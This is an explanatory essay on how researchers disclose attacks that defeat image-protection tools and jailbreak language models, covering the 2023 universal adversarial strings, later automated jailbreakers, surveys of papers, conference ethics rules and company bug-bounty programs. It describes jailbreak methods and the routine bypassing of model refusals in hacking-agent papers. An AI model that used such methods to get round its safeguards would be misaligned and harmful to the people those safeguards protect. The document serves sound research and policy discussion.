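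The best method had a median score above 40% against each tool. It did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so the developers' main objection to IMPRESS did not apply to it. Even when the researchers made no attempt to get around Glaze, raters preferred 30% of the imitations, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Glaze's developers were unable to share its code, but Hönig and colleagues could still test the program that anyone could download.

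One result makes the tools look worse than they are. The best of four imitations made from protected work beat the imitation made from unprotected work, but the researchers made only one unprotected attempt for each picture. The raters were also not artists, because most artists the researchers contacted were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limitations. This is a smaller problem, since a forger only has to satisfy customers, who are not usually artists either.

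### The dispute over disclosure

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools about their results before publishing them in June 2024. They also shared their code with Glaze's developers and offered their images to other researchers on request.

In its reply, the Glaze Project thanked the researchers for rigorous testing and for "responsibly disclosing it to us before making it public". It confirmed that the attack significantly affected the first version of Glaze and somewhat affected the second, but objected that the attack often damaged the picture, especially faces and textured art. The developers had first tested their own reconstruction of the attack, and they acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images. On the day of their reply, they released Glaze 2.1, which resisted the attack more strongly.

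The two sides disagreed about whether artists are better off with a defense that may fail. The Glaze Project understood the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replied that firewalls and spam filters are imperfect too. It also argued that artists were being harmed every day and could benefit from a tool even if somebody later broke it. It promised to keep improving Glaze and to be open about its limits, and expected artists to reapply it to their pictures when necessary.

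Hönig and colleagues argued that an insecure tool can leave artists worse off if it persuades them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. They also thought a tool with so much press coverage should give its users very high confidence that it works. They wanted to help artists decide how to protect their work, and hoped for better non-technical protection.

Which side is right depends on the artist. An artist who would have posted the work anyway loses only a little image quality by using Glaze, and may be safe from a forger who doesn't bother to remove it. An artist who posts only because of Glaze takes a risk they may not know about. Neither side gave figures for how many artists are in each group. The comparison with firewalls is weak because a forger can save a picture today and use it when a better way to remove Glaze appears.

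Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both the 2021 and the 2024 studies, defended publishing early after Zhao criticized him on a public chat server. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) argued that the right delay depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness. He had given OpenAI 90 days to repair a flaw that exposed some of ChatGPT's training data, because the company could change its service. But when someone breaks a cipher, nobody can repair the encrypted files that other people have already copied, so he thought researchers should publish at once. He put Glaze in the same category. Carlini's team gave Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a new version of Glaze, since artists might post more vulnerable pictures every day.

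### LightShed and later work

Later studies also found that the protections fail. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade, without mistaking any ordinary picture for one, and could remove the protection. The method also worked against Glaze. Removal threatens artists because it lets a company train on their pictures. Detection alone might not hurt them, since a company that discarded every Nightshade picture would be doing what they wanted. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models are enough to defeat such protections.

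LightShed's developers, at universities in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio, announced their results in June 2025 and presented the paper that August. According to Fast Company Middle East, they told the makers of the protection tools about the weaknesses. Phillip Rieger, one of the developers, said that they were "playing nice and informing the people", because malicious actors would not. The University of Cambridge said the team wanted publicity so that artists would learn of the weaknesses.

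The team was more cautious with its code, which the LightShed website offers by email request and for research only. This restriction denies companies a ready-made way to clean large collections of pictures. It does less to stop an individual forger, since Hönig and colleagues had already shown that ordinary tools were enough to get around the protections.

### Whether an embargo would help artists

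In the earlier calculation for open-weight models, secrecy was best when nobody could fix the weakness. Carlini's argument can still hold for Glaze because artists keep adding pictures, and can stop if they learn that the protection fails. Suppose artists have posted 1 million pictures with Glaze and add 10,000 a day. If researchers publish an attack today and artists stop relying on the tool, forgers can use the attack on 1 million pictures. After a 90-day embargo, they could use it on 1.9 million. A better version of Glaze at the end of the embargo would protect later pictures, but not the 900,000 posted during it.

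This calculation assumes that the attack would have become public anyway. If it would otherwise have stayed secret, publishing it gives many more forgers a way to exploit the pictures already online. Carlini's claim that basically all the possible damage has already happened is therefore too strong as a general rule. But it is reasonable for Glaze, because the 2024 attacks used techniques older than the tool, and IMPRESS had already described a similar idea.

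Artists must also hear about an attack and be able to act on it. As a student, Carlini found a serious flaw in the enrollment system at the University of California, Berkeley, and kept it secret for four years. Nobody left at the university could fix it, and students had to use the system, so a warning would not have helped them. Artists can stop using Glaze, but those who find clients through an online portfolio cannot easily stop posting. Privately warning the tool's makers shortly before an attack becomes public helps these artists if it leads to a better version when the attack is published, as it did with Glaze 2.1.

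### What a rule against evasion tools would do

Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade all calculate small changes to an image that mislead a model, so a broad rule against adversarial tools would probably cover them. It would be much less likely to cover the ordinary image software that defeats them, so artists could lose Glaze while forgers kept the software they use. Exempting published code, as US export controls do, would favor Fawkes over Glaze, whose developers kept the code closed to make attacks harder.

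Laws that depend on intent are safer for people who alter their own pictures, because these users are not breaking into anyone's computer. Nightshade is the hardest case, since its developers designed it to spoil a model's training. A prosecutor might call that damage to a computer system, but the artist could answer that it affects only companies that choose to copy the picture.

A government could also exempt people who alter their own photos or artwork. This would protect most legitimate users, but also a criminal who uses Fawkes to hide from the police. Punishing the crime itself avoids this problem. The people who wore masks to claim unemployment benefits through ID.me committed fraud because they lied about who they were, and a fraud law doesn't have to define which ways of fooling a camera are acceptable.

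Banning tools that remove the protection would not help artists much either, because the same software has many ordinary uses. An effective law would have to restrict what companies and forgers do with other people's pictures. Both sides of the dispute see a need for such legal protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues called for limits on face recognition, and the Glaze Project describes its program as a way to protect artists "while longer term (legal, regulatory) efforts take hold".

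## What researchers publish and withhold about attacks on language models

Carlini wanted to publish the attack on Glaze immediately because nobody could repair the pictures already online. Attacks on chatbots are harder to classify, since a company can block a particular jailbreak within days but may never remove the weakness behind it. Researchers who found such attacks between 2023 and 2026 differed considerably in what they released, whom they told first and how long they waited.

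### The release of July 2023

In July 2023, Zou, Wang, Carlini and three colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which presented a program to search for strings of characters that make a chatbot answer forbidden requests. The search uses a model's parameters, so they ran it on open-weight models, but many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

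"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" was published with its method, code and some working attack strings. The researchers acknowledged that this could help people produce harmful content. But the technique was simple and resembled earlier published work, and they thought "any dedicated team" could discover it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they judged the extra harm to be small for now. They expected the risk to grow as companies let language models act on their own, and hoped that publication would make the danger clear and lead to more research.

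The argument about handwritten jailbreaks was reasonable in 2023 but explicitly temporary. A researcher releasing a similar program today would have to consider what current models can do. The claim that the technique resembled earlier work is harder to assess. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account of the project by the same researchers, calls the technique "the first-ever automated jailbreaking method" for large language models. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Somesh Jha, a specialist in AI security at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, considered the paper "a game changer". A new method can build on known ideas, but the argument that releasing it gives attackers little becomes weaker the more the paper changes the field.

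According to Metz, the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attacks earlier in the week of publication, so the companies had a few days' notice at most. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reports that the researchers also told Meta and that the companies took preliminary measures. A few days may be enough to block particular strings, and Zou and colleagues expected the ones in the paper to stop working. But even 90 days might not have been enough to fix the underlying weakness. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" because anyone could quickly create as many new attacks as they wanted.

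The researchers also withheld some of their strings to prevent widespread misuse. This kept those strings from people who could only copy and paste, but anyone able to run the released code could generate more.

Carlini took a similar approach in an earlier project on Chrome browser extensions. He let the developers fix the specific flaws he had found, then published because the flaws belonged to a wider class that other developers needed to know about.

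### What followed from the release

Other researchers soon built on the work. AdvBench, the paper's collection of 520 harmful requests, became a standard source of test material. Zou also worked on HarmBench, a benchmark for automated attacks, whose developers compared the search program with other methods and used it in training a model to resist attacks, as the engineer at the bank would want to do. Zou and colleagues later wrote that their paper had started "a gold rush of research" on both jailbreaking and defense.

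Javier Rando, who had worked on the 2024 tests of Glaze, thought much of this research was not worth doing. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, Rando complained that jailbreaks were becoming "a new ImageNet competition", referring to the collection of labeled pictures that researchers used for years to compete for slightly better scores. Rando advised against working on new jailbreaks without a very good reason and wanted researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead.

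Rando's criticism applies to the wave of jailbreak papers, not to the decision to release code in 2023. By Rando's standard, the 2023 paper does well because it revealed a new problem. A later paper that raises the success rate by a few percentage points does badly, since attackers get a better tool and defenders learn little from it. The standard is hard to apply because researchers have to judge their own work. Rando agreed with critics who said that people tend to believe their own paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help decide.

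### Longer notice and partial releases

In April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that exploited the very long inputs newer models accept. It had already briefed other AI developers and added some protections to its own systems. It published partly because the attack was so simple that others would probably soon find it. An AI company can easily brief its competitors, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that outside researchers often lack a reliable way to reach even one company.

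Two groups can find the same attack at about the same time. Carlini describes a method for copying part of a language model through the service that hosts it. His team reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem before the team published. A week later, another group published the same attack, which it had found independently. If OpenAI had needed one more week and Carlini's team had waited, the attack would have become public before the fix was ready. This is only one case, but it shows that an embargo can nearly fail even when neither side does anything wrong.

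In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, built an AI attacker that talks to a chatbot over several messages, and tested it on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the companies, because the successful attacks used widely known approaches and so, in the researcher's view, revealed no new vulnerability. That is a fair reason not to delay publication, but a weaker one for not sending the companies the prompts, since a company may know about an approach without knowing which wording still gets past its latest model.

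Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts and descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, but offered to share them with researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley also announced the release of the attacking model, which was trained because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Only four of the 15 test conversations ended in a jailbreak, so the policy keeps a few prompts private while giving people a model that can write new ones. *All you need to break LLMs* takes a similar approach.

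How much researchers publish about an attack seems to depend more on who found it and how new they thought it was than on any rule the whole field accepts. These cases don't show a steady move toward secrecy. The UK AI Security Institute gave at least six weeks' notice of its automated jailbreak in February 2026 and withheld important details, but other researchers still released code that year.

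### What surveys of the field show

Two surveys cover larger numbers of papers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examines peer-reviewed research on the security of language models. *Recognition Without Mitigation* audits AI agents built to attack computers using a language model, so its results are only indirect evidence about how researchers publish attacks on the models themselves.

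| | Lent and colleagues | *Recognition Without Mitigation* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 80, from 2019 to 2024 | 54, from 2023 to 2026 |
| Discussed ethics | 39 | 37 |
| Mentioned possible misuse | 37% | 31 papers (57%) |
| Released material | Usable code in about 64% | Code in 21 papers, prompts in another 6 |
| Said they had reported an attack on a model to its maker | None | None of the 9 that bypassed a model's safeguards |

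In their audit of hacking agents, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito also checked whether each paper had a concrete countermeasure. A paper passed if its authors had reported a flaw to someone who could fix it, restricted access to their program for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Eight of the 54 papers passed. About a third pass if general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, also counts. By contrast, 49 papers described precautions for the researchers' own experiments, such as running the agent in a sandbox.

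Papers that acknowledged dual use were no less likely to release code or prompts. Of the 27 papers that released either, 19 acknowledged dual use, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. Some researchers may have discussed misuse because they were releasing something. Only four papers said they withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, while 23 did not mention whether it was available.

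The nine papers that bypassed a model's safeguards are the most relevant to jailbreaks. The researchers needed a language model to carry out hacking steps it would normally refuse, and they bypassed the refusals as a routine part of the setup. Happe and Cito think researchers now see such a bypass as a by-product rather than a finding to report. Model makers may therefore be missing useful reports from researchers who weren't studying jailbreaks.

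Both surveys measure what researchers wrote, and a team could have warned a company without mentioning it in the paper. Lent and colleagues also found that many papers attacked older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers who attacked their own models had no outside company to warn. Their survey excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, including the one by Zou and colleagues, who did warn the companies. Advance notice was therefore probably less rare than the survey suggests, but it is still striking that none of the 80 papers mentioned it.

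In their surveys, Happe and Cito worry that attackers can use published code directly, while Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failure because defenders need it to test their systems. They disagree partly because the code does different things. A program that breaks into computers is dangerous to anyone with a vulnerable machine, but one that fools an old text classifier may threaten nobody. A single rule on releasing code would be too strict for some of these papers or too lax for others.

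Lent and colleagues recommend giving affected companies 60 to 90 days' notice and saying so in the paper. They suggest trying to contact the makers of open-weight models too, or the sites that host them. Researchers should publish code when appropriate and otherwise explain why not. If the code is too dangerous to release, they should consider whether to publish the paper at all.

### From staged release to conference rules

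The debate about what AI researchers should publish began before chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes how OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages influenced others. The developers of Grover, a similar text generator, kept their largest version private, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The programmer Connor Leahy rebuilt the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but withheld it to support responsible release.

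Crootof also warned that companies could exaggerate a danger to hide research for commercial reasons. The suggested remedy was that they explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticize a weak excuse. This works fairly well for a text generator, whose abilities people can observe, but less well for a jailbreak, because a detailed explanation of why it is dangerous may reveal how to do it.

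The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and other organizations, followed in 2021 with a white paper containing six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its project also set out options between full publication and secrecy. Researchers could wait until safeguards were ready, publish in stages, announce a release date in advance, or share their work on request. They could hold a result back until another group was about to publish something similar.

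The group found coordinated disclosure difficult to apply to AI because it was often unclear whom to notify, although a closed model has a developer who can be contacted. The group also worried that a conference might reject a paper because a cautious team had withheld some of its data. According to Maple and colleagues, the developers of JailbreakBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, similarly require people who submit attacks to make them public.

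By 2026, security conferences had made some of these ideas mandatory. The table shows the rules at six of these conferences, as *Recognition Without Mitigation* describes them.

| Rule | Required | Encouraged, or required only in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P | CCS, NDSS |
| Weighing harms against benefits | USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS | IEEE S&P, CCS |
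| Steps to reduce harm | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Discussion of dual use | None | USENIX Security, CCS |
| Coordinated disclosure | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |

All six can reject a paper that breaks their ethics rules, even AsiaCCS, which has only brief guidance. USENIX Security is the most demanding. Authors must identify who could be affected, explain why they decided to go ahead, and either describe how they have reduced the risks or list those that remain.

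Only 20 of the 54 papers on hacking agents had the separate ethics section that two of the conferences now require, but most appeared before the new rules. Happe and Cito doubt the rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by writing about harm without preventing any. A team could release its attack program, list misuse as a remaining risk and still comply, unless reviewers objected. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly what researchers are releasing and how defenders can protect themselves.

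Conferences also have little control over when attacks become public. Zou and colleagues posted their paper and code online, and Lent and colleagues note that many papers on attack methods appear this way. Rejecting such a paper months later can deny the researchers credit, but it cannot make the attack secret again. The threat of rejection can deter researchers from releasing an attack only if they consider it before they post.

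### The MLCommons release criteria

MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, published more detailed guidance with its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues reject the assumption that researchers should publish everything by default. Before disclosing a weakness, they consider how severe it is, whether anyone can patch it, whether the attack transfers to other models, how easily the attack scales, and what consequences publication could have.

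For their own benchmark, they considered the worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected. They also asked whether the content had any lawful use, whether the harm was reversible, how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. The last question matters because a chatbot's instructions add little for someone who already knows how to build a weapon but can't get the materials.

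This led Maple and colleagues to different decisions for different subjects. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect to publish only combined results for all the models, because a ranking could direct attackers to the weakest one. They first treated the sexual exploitation of children with the same caution. But child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse, so they plan to publish those results later. This shows why researchers should consult people outside their field, since a security researcher might not have known who needed the figures.

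Another reason they withheld the breakdown by subject for each model was that they thought results this sensitive should come with margins of error. They could not yet calculate these properly because the AI judges still made too many mistakes and each subject had only 24 original requests. An inaccurate figure could unfairly damage a company's reputation or falsely reassure its customers.

MLCommons keeps the prompts private partly for security and partly because developers could train their models on public prompts and score well without making the models safer in general. The second reason is more convincing because it holds even if every technique in the benchmark is already well known. MLCommons took the techniques from published research, practitioners and community submissions rather than inventing any, so a determined attacker could find much of the same material elsewhere.

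### Applying the criteria to two findings

Two hypothetical jailbreaks illustrate the criteria. One makes a company's closed model write scripts for telephone scams. The other makes an open-weight model explain how to make a dangerous pathogen more infectious.

| | Scam jailbreak, closed model | Pathogen jailbreak, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Victims lose money | Many people could die |
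| Transferability | Fails on four other models | Works on three of five other models |
| Scalability | Someone has to adapt each prompt by hand | A program can produce new prompts |
| Patchability | The maker can block it in three weeks | Nobody can repair existing copies |
| Downstream consequences | Other companies can learn from the fix | Attackers can keep using it for years |

The researcher who found the scam jailbreak should tell the chatbot's maker, wait for a fix and test whether it works. After that, publishing the method and success rate would do little harm and could help other companies. The researcher might even publish the original prompt once it stopped working, though a slightly altered version could still get through. If the maker ignored the report, the researcher could warn the public that the chatbot helps with scams without printing the prompt.

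Researchers should publish much less about the pathogen jailbreak. They should give the details to the makers of the affected models, who can improve their next versions even though they cannot repair the old ones. They should probably also tell makers of closed models, since the strings from 2023 were also developed on open-weight models and then worked on closed ones. The public report could state that several open-weight models fail in this area but leave out the method, code and prompts. It would also not name the weakest model, following MLCommons' approach to weapons, although this means a laboratory choosing a model for its staff would not know which one to avoid.

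Pasting in a prompt is much easier than retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing, so publishing the pathogen jailbreak would help people who lack the skill to retrain one. Withholding it achieves nothing against people who have that skill. By Maple and colleagues' test of what an attacker gains, the value of withholding the jailbreak therefore depends on how difficult the alternatives are.

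What a researcher should publish depends on more than whether the flaw can be patched. If the open-weight jailbreak only made the model write rude poems, the researcher could publish everything, even though nobody could fix it. A jailbreak that gets an open-weight model to write phishing emails falls in between and is harder to judge. It is easy to use on a large scale and impossible to recall, but criminals can already write such emails in other ways. MLCommons does not say how much weight each criterion should have, so two careful reviewers could reach different decisions.

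### What withholding costs

Keeping prompts and answers private makes a study harder to check. The success rate of a jailbreak depends heavily on who decides what counts as success. Owiredu-Ashley used three AI judges, which often disagreed about whether a chatbot had refused completely or acknowledged the topic while declining. Maple and colleagues found that AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can read the answers.

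Maple and colleagues propose letting authorized reviewers examine the full evidence in private. Confidential appendices could support a paper's claims, and dated submissions could protect a researcher's credit for a discovery. Under their own arrangement, one member organization of MLCommons has so far reviewed the attack code. That is better than asking readers to trust the results, but a member is less independent than an outside critic.

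Private access also favors people who are already well connected. The Partnership on AI warned that vetting requests takes a lot of work and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping, and Crootof made a similar point about large institutions. Owiredu-Ashley had no institutional funding and trained the attacking model partly on the public collections AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. This work might not have been possible if the collections' developers had shared them only with established laboratories. But a criminal could use the same collections to train a similar attacker, which is a reason for caution about releasing them.

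Lent and colleagues argue that withholding code harms defenders more than attackers, because a determined criminal will take the time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while a company's busy security staff may never do so. This argument is persuasive when many organizations have to defend themselves separately, but less so when one company runs the model for everyone, since the researcher can send the code to that company alone. It has also become less persuasive now that AI agents can help busy defenders rebuild published attacks.

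Defenders need attacks both to train their models and to test them, but the same prompts cannot serve both purposes well, because a model that has already seen the test prompts may pass without being able to resist new attacks. MLCommons publishes a practice set for its ordinary safety benchmark and keeps the official test private. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons could do the same with jailbreaks by publishing older ones that companies have blocked, but people could still use them against old copies of open-weight models.

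## How AI companies receive reports of jailbreaks

A researcher who wants to warn an AI company before publishing a jailbreak has to find someone there who will accept the report. Suppose a biologist discovers a prompt that makes a leading chatbot answer almost any question about dangerous pathogens. If OpenAI or Anthropic made the chatbot, the biologist can apply to join a private program that pays for such findings, but must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) promising to keep them secret. Google takes these reports through a feedback button, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, takes them by email.

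Barton-Cooper and Gleave write partly from their own experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. It included redacted screenshots of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but the only response was an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. Those companies do listen, but they dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Both writers want to change the system and give only their side of these exchanges, but the companies' published rules support much of their account.

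### The closed programs for biology

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area. It now offers up to $35,000 through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which mainly targets biology. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of the company's latest model. They try to get past the model's safety classifiers and can submit a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and decides the payment itself.

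In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the program's biology questions from a new conversation without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6.

A fixed set of questions makes it easier to agree on whether a jailbreak works. But the questions and the scoring are secret, so outsiders can't check whether a company has graded a report fairly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies have a reason to grade reports low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

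Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Without permission, participants may reveal only that the program exists and that they belong to it. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Secrecy is easy to justify while a company works on a fix, and it makes sense to keep the prompts and the biological answers secret permanently. It is harder to justify permanently barring participants from saying that a model had a universal jailbreak, or how long the company took to fix it.

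The NDAs may also stop people from warning other companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is legally unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each one.

### The open program for Fable 5

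Anthropic runs a program for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Researchers submit their findings through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies. Anthropic announced the program after restoring access to Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn following a US government order in June 2026.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyberattacks |
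|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Who may take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | $50,000, less for partial success | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who grades severity | Anthropic, with a private rubric | OpenAI, with a private rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
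| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programs, since after the government intervened the company needed to show it could handle cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits, but there are other possible reasons. Security researchers already expect to publish what they find, and a leaked answer about a pathogen stays dangerous after the company has fixed the model. These reasons justify some extra secrecy in biology, but not an NDA without an end date.

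The biologist might prefer to avoid the NDA altogether. Anthropic's public bug bounty rules of May 2026 exclude jailbreaks from rewards but give an email address for reporting them. In the same rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of vulnerabilities within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that such a person has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely is therefore slightly too strong in Anthropic's case.

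It is unclear whether this safe harbor covers a type of flaw that the program excludes. The safe harbor also protects researchers only from legal action, so Anthropic could still close their accounts. The rules forbid researchers to publicly disclose a vulnerability without Anthropic's written permission, and they set no deadline for granting it. Project Zero's 90-day limit gives a software maker much less control over disclosure.

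OpenAI also has a public program for reporting safety problems. When OpenAI (2026) launched it in March, the program excluded jailbreaks but included attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent. These attacks must work at least half the time. That requirement makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which a criminal could try on thousands of people. OpenAI may also accept reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take specific steps to fix them. Many jailbreaks would not qualify because they have no exact fix.

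The rewards for conventional security flaws are larger. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times the reward for a biological jailbreak. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI considers biological misuse less serious, since companies that buy software flaws have to compete with other buyers.

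### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google began to pay for flaws in its generative AI products in 2023. A year later, Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explained why it had left out jailbreaks:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.
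- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be impossible.

The point about sessions is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because if someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims are other people. Duplicates are a real difficulty, which Anthropic also faces because it pays only for novel jailbreaks. The number of possible jailbreaks is a good reason not to pay for every one, but it is a weaker objection to a program limited to universal jailbreaks in one dangerous subject, since experts find few of these in the best-defended models.

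Brown and Jaycox also described the difficulty of interpreting a report that Google's staff cannot reproduce. The staff may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the failure may happen only once in a hundred attempts. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and find ways to measure their impact and identify duplicates.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's new AI bounty program, which still excluded jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said that a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked people to report them inside its products instead.

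Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried to report jailbreaks to Google. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but received no acknowledgment. They could also fill in a legal form, which came with a warning that Google might not act. Neither option let them describe how a jailbreak worked, so engineers would see one bad answer without learning how to prevent others. Google is more open than its competitors about publication, however. Brown and Jaycox summarize its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". For flaws it does accept, Google asks for reasonable notice and time to make repairs, but does not try to control what researchers disclose.

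### How common these policies are

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They also recorded which AI flaws companies explicitly accept or exclude. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

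| Type of flaw | Companies that accept it | Companies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions to a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but they are less willing to accept reports about a model's output. Their most common reasons for rejecting reports were that the flaw had no demonstrable security impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably.

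The study's 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks represents three of the eleven companies that mentioned them. This is good evidence that explicit acceptance is rare, but it is little help in predicting what the other 253 companies would do with a report. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them. Piao and colleagues also could not see the terms of private programs, and their data end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its program for Fable 5.

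Safe harbor appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. A policy that promises safe harbor for security research may still not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if it excludes jailbreaks.

The programs also collect different information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI companies, security organizations and public databases of AI incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to, which a company needs to know to decide how fast to act. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the person had reached it, such as through a website or another company's product.

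The researchers also found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to warn all the companies has to fill out a separate form for each.

### What happens to a FLARE-AI report

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, to replace these separate forms with one. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A report goes through these stages:

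1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
2. The finder describes the flaw. Six fields are required and up to 30 are available, but the site shows only those that fit the earlier answers.
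3. The site turns the answers into a standard file that other organizations' software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers.
4. The site suggests recipients based on the report, such as the makers of the affected models, security agencies and incident databases. The finder chooses which of them should get it.
5. If the finder includes CERT/CC, the report enters the case system it already uses for software flaws. Specialists review it and, if it seems justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.
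6. CERT/CC can then give the flaw a CVE number and publish a note about it.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the last two stages. These stages suit a flaw in the software around a model better than a jailbreak, which is hard to match to a single CVE number. But CERT/CC's staff could still recognize that several companies have the same problem, which someone who has tested only one chatbot would miss.

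FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, was a demonstration when it opened on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Anyone reporting a flaw to another organization got a file and a list of places to send it. Security researchers had tried early versions with real flaws and helped improve the form, but nobody had yet measured whether the system led to more reports or faster fixes.

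Zhu and colleagues estimate that warning a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. FLARE-AI could save most of that time, but sending a working jailbreak to many recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of twelve recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. Some possible recipients are databases that publish what they receive. The biologist should therefore check the suggested list, and perhaps send most recipients a description without the prompt.

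### Sharing between companies and selling findings

Companies can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement regularly and to publish how much they use it. There are no public figures on its use, so it is hard to know whether a report to one member usually reaches the others. The agreement also does not directly help companies outside the group.

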